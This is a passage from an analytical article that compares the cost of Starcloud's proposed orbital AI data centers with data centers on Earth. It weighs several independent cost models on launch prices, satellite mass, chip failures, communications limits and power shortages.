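Orbit would also avoid the cost of the building, the grid connection and the cooling plant. Epoch AI separately estimates that building a leading AI data center costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. Johnston's figure for Earth, $12 million to $15 million per megawatt, is in line with the $14 billion. That $14 billion matters much more to Starcloud than the electricity bill, but the hardware cost matters most because Starcloud has to buy the same chips, and paying even 10% more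 for them would cancel the saving on electricity.

### Forethought's two break-even prices

Forethought gives a break-even launch price of $250 per kilogram for the power supply alone and about $100 for a complete data center.

The first figure comes from the cost of supplying 1 kW around the clock for five years. In orbit, this takes a solar array like the one on a Starlink V3 satellite, which would weigh 17.56 kg and cost $1,198 to make. Forethought assumes that the cells lose 8% of their output each year, so the array starts 52% larger than it needs to be. On Earth, an off-grid supply with solar panels, 12 hours of batteries and a backup gas turbine costs $5,590. The break-even price is:

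($5,590 − $1,198) ÷ 17.56 kg ≈ $250 per kilogram

The result depends heavily on which ground system is used for comparison. Without the gas turbine, the ground system needs enough batteries for several cloudy days and costs $20,307, which raises the break-even price to about $1,090. At $50 per kilogram, Forethought estimates that power in orbit would cost $0.025 to $0.045 per kWh, less than any source on Earth today.

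Two of Forethought's assumptions favor orbit. It spreads the cost of the ground system over only five years, although solar panels can last for decades. If the ground system lasted ten years and the array in orbit lasted five, the break-even price would fall from $250 to about $91. Forethought also assumes that the array in orbit costs only $0.75 per watt. At $5 per watt, the lowest future price Gaalema and colleagues give, the array would cost about $8,000 before launch, more than the whole gas-backed system on Earth.

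Forethought compares the costs of three designs for complete data centers on Earth with three in orbit. Each design includes $25.6 billion of computing hardware per gigawatt. Forethought spreads the other construction costs on Earth over 20 years but assumes that everything in orbit is replaced after five.

| Scenario, per gigawatt | Cost over five years | Cost without computing hardware |
|---|---|---|
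| Earth, grid power | $37.6 billion | $12.0 billion |
| Earth, off-grid with solar and gas | $36.8 billion | $11.2 billion |
| Earth, off-grid with solar and batteries | $42.5 billion | $16.9 billion |
| Orbit, launches at $250/kg | $48.2 billion | $22.6 billion |
| Orbit, launches at $100/kg | $35.0 billion | $9.4 billion |
| Orbit, launches at $50/kg | $30.3 billion | $4.7 billion |

With launch at $250 per kilogram, computing in orbit costs 28% more than in a data center on the grid. It costs 7% less at $100 per kilogram and 19% less at $50, but these two scenarios also assume lighter servers and better radiators. Forethought estimates that SpaceX could launch for about $93 per kilogram if each stage of Starship flew ten times, and for about $51 if each flew 25 times. These are SpaceX's costs, not the prices it would charge Starcloud.

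Forethought's estimate of $4 billion per gigawatt for satellite hardware, or $800,000 for a 200 kW satellite, may be too low. A commenter on the analysis at the Effective Altruism Forum objected that this amount has to cover propulsion, steering, laser links, assembly and testing.

Forethought calls Starcloud's published estimates "overly optimistic", but adds that the company may have engineering ideas that aren't in the model. It describes Starcloud's design as modules docked to a central spine, which was the 2024 plan, so this judgment doesn't directly apply to Starcloud-3.

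### Turyshev's condition

Turyshev asks whether a design can meet all its requirements at once. For each kilowatt of computing, it has to satisfy:

(launch + construction cost per kg) × mass per kilowatt + communications + operations ≤ cost of infrastructure on Earth

Cooling enters through the mass. In his main example, the solar array weighs 16.9 kg/kW and the radiator 12.5, and the rest of the satellite brings the total to between 34 and 59. The work must also exchange little enough data with the ground to fit through the satellite's links. Finally, he multiplies the cost by a penalty for satellites that fail early:

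penalty = λT ÷ (1 − e^(−λT))

Here λ is the yearly loss rate and T is the planned life. With a 10% yearly loss rate and a five-year life, the penalty is 1.27.

Suppose a satellite weighs 40 kg/kW and replaces infrastructure that costs $20,000 per kilowatt, in the middle of Turyshev's range of $10,000 to $40,000. Building and launching the satellite can then cost at most $500 per kilogram in total. That limit falls to $400 if communications and operations add $4,000 per kilowatt, and to about $294 if the penalty of 1.27 also applies. With Epoch AI's figure of $14,000 per kilowatt for infrastructure on Earth, the limit would be $350 before either adjustment.

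Turyshev concludes that computing for customers on Earth is the hardest business to make competitive. Processing data from other satellites looks better because less data has to be sent to the ground. Starcloud is starting with this kind of work.

### Would repairs help?

Starcloud plans to replace its satellites rather than repair them. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) works out what a repairable system would need. In its example, ten 100 kW satellites supply 1 MW, with one in reserve, and robots swap about 200 computing cartridges of 5 kW each.

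The robots would carry out about 400 jobs a year for each megawatt. About 70 of these would deal with failures or worn-out parts, and the rest would be planned upgrades. The equipment for this work raises the mass to 50–75 kg/kW. Supply flights would bring 5.3 to 9.0 tonnes of parts and other supplies a year, with a central estimate of 6.6 tonnes.

At $100 per kilogram, launching 6.6 tonnes a year would cost $660,000, more than the $590,000 a year that electricity for a megawatt of computing costs on Earth. If Starcloud-3 satellites reach their mass target of 15 kg/kW, they would need only 3 tonnes of replacements per megawatt each year, so discarding satellites would make more sense than repairing them. At 40 kg/kW, replacements would weigh 8 tonnes a year, and repairs would start to look competitive.

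### Communications limit training far more than inference

Turyshev calculates that a satellite with 1 MW of computing could exchange at most 14.8 gigabytes with the ground for each kilowatt-hour of computing. This assumes one laser link with a peak speed of 200 gigabits per second, four ground stations that each have clear skies half the time, and contact with the ground 20% of the time. The same link on a 200 kW satellite would allow about 74 gigabytes per kilowatt-hour.

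Text traffic would be far below the limit. Gaalema and colleagues estimate that Rubin GPUs use 0.213 joules per token, so one kilowatt-hour produces about 17 million tokens, or roughly 70 megabytes of text. Even if the customers' prompts were ten times as long as the answers, the traffic would be about 1% of the limit. The amount of data is therefore not the obstacle for chatbots, although Turyshev considers interactive services poor candidates for orbit. Video and work that constantly reads large files on Earth would come much closer to the limit.

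Sending 15 gigabytes per kilowatt-hour through another company's network, at one cent per gigabyte, would cost about $1,050 a year per kilowatt of computing at 80% use. That is nearly twice the electricity bill on Earth. Sending only text would cost around $50 a year, even with the long prompts. Starcloud plans to use other companies' laser networks, so its costs will depend on what they charge and what its customers send.

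Training a large model is a different problem because thousands of satellites would have to exchange data. Van Berkel compares 8,000 racks in a data center on Earth with 8,000 satellites of about 100 kW each. The racks have to combine their corrections to the model at every training step, so he calculates how much data can pass between one half of the network and the other. The figure is 28,800 terabytes per second on Earth. For satellites with Starlink's 100-gigabit lasers, it would be 2.25 terabytes per second in a flat grid and 10 in a cube.

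Training in orbit would therefore cost at least 100 times as much, though van Berkel calls this a rough indication. Laser links 100 times faster would narrow the gap but not close it. He thinks it is optimistic to expect cost-effective training of leading models in orbit even within ten years. He thinks inference is promising if each satellite can run a model by itself, which will probably take more efficient chips.

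Van Berkel estimates that launching 1 GW would cost $2 billion at $200 per kilogram, which he calls modest beside the $35 billion to $60 billion he gives for a data center on Earth. His estimate assumes Elon Musk's target of 10 kg/kW and leaves out the cost of building the satellites. With Starcloud's mass target and launch price, the launch would cost $7.5 billion. Van Berkel credits Starcloud with first setting out the idea of orbital data centers and lists the benefits it claims, but he doesn't test its figures.

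### Failed chips and lost satellites

When a GPU fails on Earth, a technician replaces it, and the new one uses the same power supply and cooling. In orbit, the part of the satellite that served the dead chip goes to waste. Forethought assumes that 9% of chips fail each year, based on a cluster of 16,384 H100s at Meta that had 419 hardware failures in 54 days. Over five years the loss is:

1 − 0.91⁵ ≈ 38%

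Forethought therefore adds 38% to the cost of launches and all hardware except chips. It adds nothing for failed chips because an operator on Earth has to replace them too. At a launch price of $100 per kilogram, this adds about $2.6 billion per gigawatt. Without this addition, orbit's 7% cost advantage over a grid-connected data center would double.

How much extra hardware Starcloud needs depends on what it promises its customers. The loss reaches 38% at the end of the fifth year but averages about 20% over the five years. Making up for the average loss would take 25% more hardware, by Turyshev's formula, while guaranteeing full capacity until the last day would take 60% more.

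The failure rate is also uncertain. Meta's 419 failures in 54 days equal 17% of the GPUs a year, so the 9% figure must exclude some of them. Some faults also need only a restart. Satellites avoid dust and humidity but are exposed to ionizing radiation and, in the eclipse season, repeated heating and cooling.

Losing a whole satellite is much worse, because working chips are lost with it. Turyshev sets a target of losing 1 to 3% of 100 kW satellites a year. At a 2% annual loss and Forethought's hardware prices, the lost chips would cost about $1.3 billion per gigawatt over five years, or 44% of the saving on electricity. At 10%, they would cost $6.9 billion, more than twice that saving.

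### Chips can outlast a five-year satellite

An operator on Earth can keep old chips for less demanding work or sell them. Epoch AI estimates that the yearly cost of the data center it modeled would fall from $8.5 billion to about $7 billion if the computing equipment lasted seven years instead of the roughly five implied by its main estimate. The $1.5 billion saved each year is about 2.5 times the electricity bill. If operators on Earth can get seven years from their equipment while Starcloud's satellites burn up after five, they gain more from the extra two years than Starcloud gains from free power.

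Resale has a similar effect. If five-year-old hardware sold for 10% of its original price, an operator on Earth would recover about $2.6 billion per gigawatt, nearly as much as it spent on electricity.

Rapid progress in chips would not help Starcloud either. If customers wanted new chips every three years, Epoch AI's data center would cost about $13 billion a year, with electricity making up less than 5% of that. An operator on Earth could install the new chips in the same building, but Starcloud would have to launch new satellites. Turyshev adds a penalty for chips becoming outdated. If chips on Earth improve by 20% a year and 10% of satellites fail, his factor rises from 1.27 to 1.93. Only part of this increase is a disadvantage of orbit, because chips on Earth also become outdated between replacements.

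Starcloud has one advantage with old chips, because a satellite's power stays free. On Earth, chips stop being worth running when they earn less than their electricity costs. A satellite that kept working for seven years could earn money throughout, provided it had enough propellant and permission to stay in orbit.

### Estimates from consultants and market analysts

BCG, a consulting firm, estimates that a megawatt of computing capacity today costs $660 million to $750 million over 20 years in orbit and $230 million to $300 million on Earth. Orbit is therefore 2.5 to 3 times as expensive. BCG expects the ratio to fall to about 1.5 over the next decade. It could reach 1.1 to 1.2 with very cheap launches, larger satellites and few failures.

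Launches account for only about a fifth of BCG's total for orbit. Even if they were free, computing in orbit would cost about twice as much as on Earth. GPUs account for about half of the total, or $330 million to $375 million per megawatt, which is more than the entire cost on Earth. BCG must therefore expect GPUs in orbit to cost much more or to need replacing much more often.

BCG's view of ionizing radiation may be part of the reason. BCG writes that unprotected electronics in low Earth orbit can fail within 30 to 50 days. This is hard to reconcile with Google's beam test, in which a chip survived 20 times the dose expected over five years behind 10 mm of aluminum. BCG also considers satellite failure rates of 5 to 30% without saying whether they are annual or lifetime rates. BCG therefore looks too pessimistic about shielded chips in its cost ratio for orbit, though its basic point about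 failures is sound.

The highest estimates come from ABI Research, a technology analysis firm. Its *Energy Shortage Motivates Orbital Data Centers* uses a model based on Starcloud's pilot launch to estimate that an H100 costs "at least an order of magnitude" more in orbit than on Earth. The firm's *Data Centers in Space* (2026) raises the estimate, saying the cost could be 78 times as high or more.

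Starcloud-1 was also much more expensive than computing on Earth. Starcloud spent about $3 million to build and launch it. Renting an H100 on Earth for five years at $2 an hour would cost about $88,000, so the satellite cost 34 times as much, even if its H100 could have run without a break. A prototype is a poor guide to the cost of mass-produced satellites, and ABI Research expects the cost per watt in orbit to match Earth's by 2035. It forecasts that the whole industry will have 1.5 GW of computing in orbit by then, less than a tenth of Starcloud's goal of 20 GW.

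Futurum's *Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap* (2026) estimates that data centers cost about $75 per watt in orbit and $17 on Earth, excluding the computers, and attributes most of the difference to launches. It argues that the gap will shrink because Nvidia's next systems suggest a cost approaching $100 per watt on Earth. But that figure probably includes the computers, which a satellite operator would also have to buy.

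In *To Boldly Go*, Nishball, Myana and Holbrook (2026) of the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis expect computing in orbit to cost the same as on Earth in the late 2030s, though they think some orbital data centers could be viable sooner. Their model includes shielding, steering, propellant, the ground network, assembly and testing, several of which Starcloud's white paper left out.

### Why the models disagree

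The table compares the main estimates with Starcloud's. The masses for Forethought are derived from radiators' share of its designs, and those for BCG from its launch cost figures.

| Model | Launch price | Mass per kilowatt | Satellite life | Result for orbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starcloud | $500/kg | 15 kg/kW | 5 years | Matches Earth |
| Forethought, conservative | $250/kg | about 44 kg/kW | 5 years | 28% more expensive |
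| Forethought, median | $100/kg | about 35 kg/kW | 5 years | 7% cheaper |
| Turyshev, May | $250–1,000/kg, including construction | 40 kg/kW | 5 years in examples | Break-even before communications, operations and failures |
| Turyshev, August | – | 50–75 kg/kW | Parts replaced every 3–15 years | Assumes a reason to be in orbit |
| van Berkel | $200/kg | 10 kg/kW | about 5 years | Inference may be feasible; training at least 100 times the cost |
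| BCG, today | $1,500/kg | 20 kg/kW | 5–7 years | 2.5–3 times the cost |
| BCG, in 5–10 years | about $500/kg | 10 kg/kW | – | 1.5–1.8 times the cost |
| ABI Research | – | – | 3–5 years | At least 10 times the cost today; parity by 2035 |

BCG's scenario for the next decade has the same launch price as Starcloud's and an even lighter satellite, but computing in orbit still costs at least 50% more than on Earth. Launch prices therefore can't explain why the two estimates differ.

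Putting Starcloud's inputs into one model shows what does. Turyshev spreads construction and launch costs over the equipment's life, with interest, and adds yearly running costs. To do this, Epoch AI charges 24% of the purchase price each year for servers and 13% for buildings, which last longer. Van Berkel's figures put labor, maintenance, taxes and land on Earth at about $300 a year per kilowatt. Apart from the chips, each kilowatt on Earth then costs:

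0.13 × $14,000 + $591 for electricity + $300 ≈ $2,710 a year

Starcloud's satellites last about as long as servers, so the 24% rate applies. With Johnston's $5 million of hardware per megawatt, 15 kg/kW and launches at $500 per kilogram, a kilowatt in orbit costs:

0.24 × ($5,000 + 15 × $500) = $3,000 a year

Computing in orbit costs about 11% more than on the ground, before counting failures or communications costs. Starcloud would break even at a launch price of $420 per kilogram, not far below its own threshold. The next table shows the results under different values for the assumptions that Starcloud has yet to prove.

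| Assumptions | Break-even launch price |
|---|---|
| Starcloud's inputs, no failures | $420/kg |
| 10% of computing capacity lost each year | $260/kg |
| 40 kg/kW, no failures | $157/kg |
| 40 kg/kW and 10% lost each year | $97/kg |
| 15 kg/kW, hardware at $10 million per megawatt, no failures | $86/kg |
| The same hardware price and 10% lost each year | None, even if launches were free |

Assuming a heavier satellite and a realistic failure rate is enough to lower Starcloud's launch-price threshold to about $100 per kilogram, which matches Forethought's estimate. The hardware price matters just as much. If hardware cost twice what Johnston expects, Starcloud would need launches at under $90 per kilogram even if nothing failed.

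Starcloud can reply that the independent models rely on existing hardware. Forethought acknowledges that it "did not try hard to optimize beyond today's space hardware", and nobody has yet built satellites designed to supply computing at the lowest possible mass. It is therefore reasonable to expect some improvement, but Starcloud needs to cut the mass in Forethought's median scenario by more than half.

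### Would power shortages on Earth change the result?

Starcloud's other reply is that data centers on Earth can't get enough electricity at any price. Forethought says connecting to the grid can take up to five years in many US regions, and ABI Research reports waits of ten years in some markets. One industry tracker estimates that local opposition had blocked or delayed more than $98 billion of US projects by mid-2025. The consulting firm Bain argues that a sustained slowdown in construction on Earth would be the strongest sign of demand for orbital data centers.

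The queues for grid connections probably exaggerate the shortage. ITIF, a US technology policy institute, points out in *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026) that developers file speculative requests and apply for the same project in several places, though it accepts that the grid is under pressure.

A company that can't wait for a grid connection can also generate its own power. xAI opened its Memphis data center in 122 days with the help of on-site gas turbines. In Forethought's model, an off-grid data center with solar panels and gas costs slightly less than one on the grid, so a long queue alone is not a reason to pay more for orbit. But gas turbines also have waiting lists, and an off-grid data center that runs on solar panels and batteries costs $4.9 billion more per gigawatt than one on the grid. Interpolating between Forethought's scenarios suggests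 that this difference would raise the launch price at which orbit breaks even from about $130 to $185 per kilogram. Futurum also expects orbit to match the cost of off-grid data centers first, while data centers already on the grid stay cheaper for most work.

Higher electricity prices on Earth would help Starcloud by a similar amount. If they doubled, the break-even launch price with Starcloud's inputs would rise from $420 to about $580 per kilogram, above the company's $500 threshold. For a 40 kg/kW satellite with 10% yearly losses, the break-even price would rise only from $97 to about $146 per kilogram.

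Launch limits could also delay computing in orbit. Forethought notes that US regulators had approved Starship launch sites for at most 145 flights a year, while keeping 88,000 Starcloud satellites in service would take 352 flights a year.
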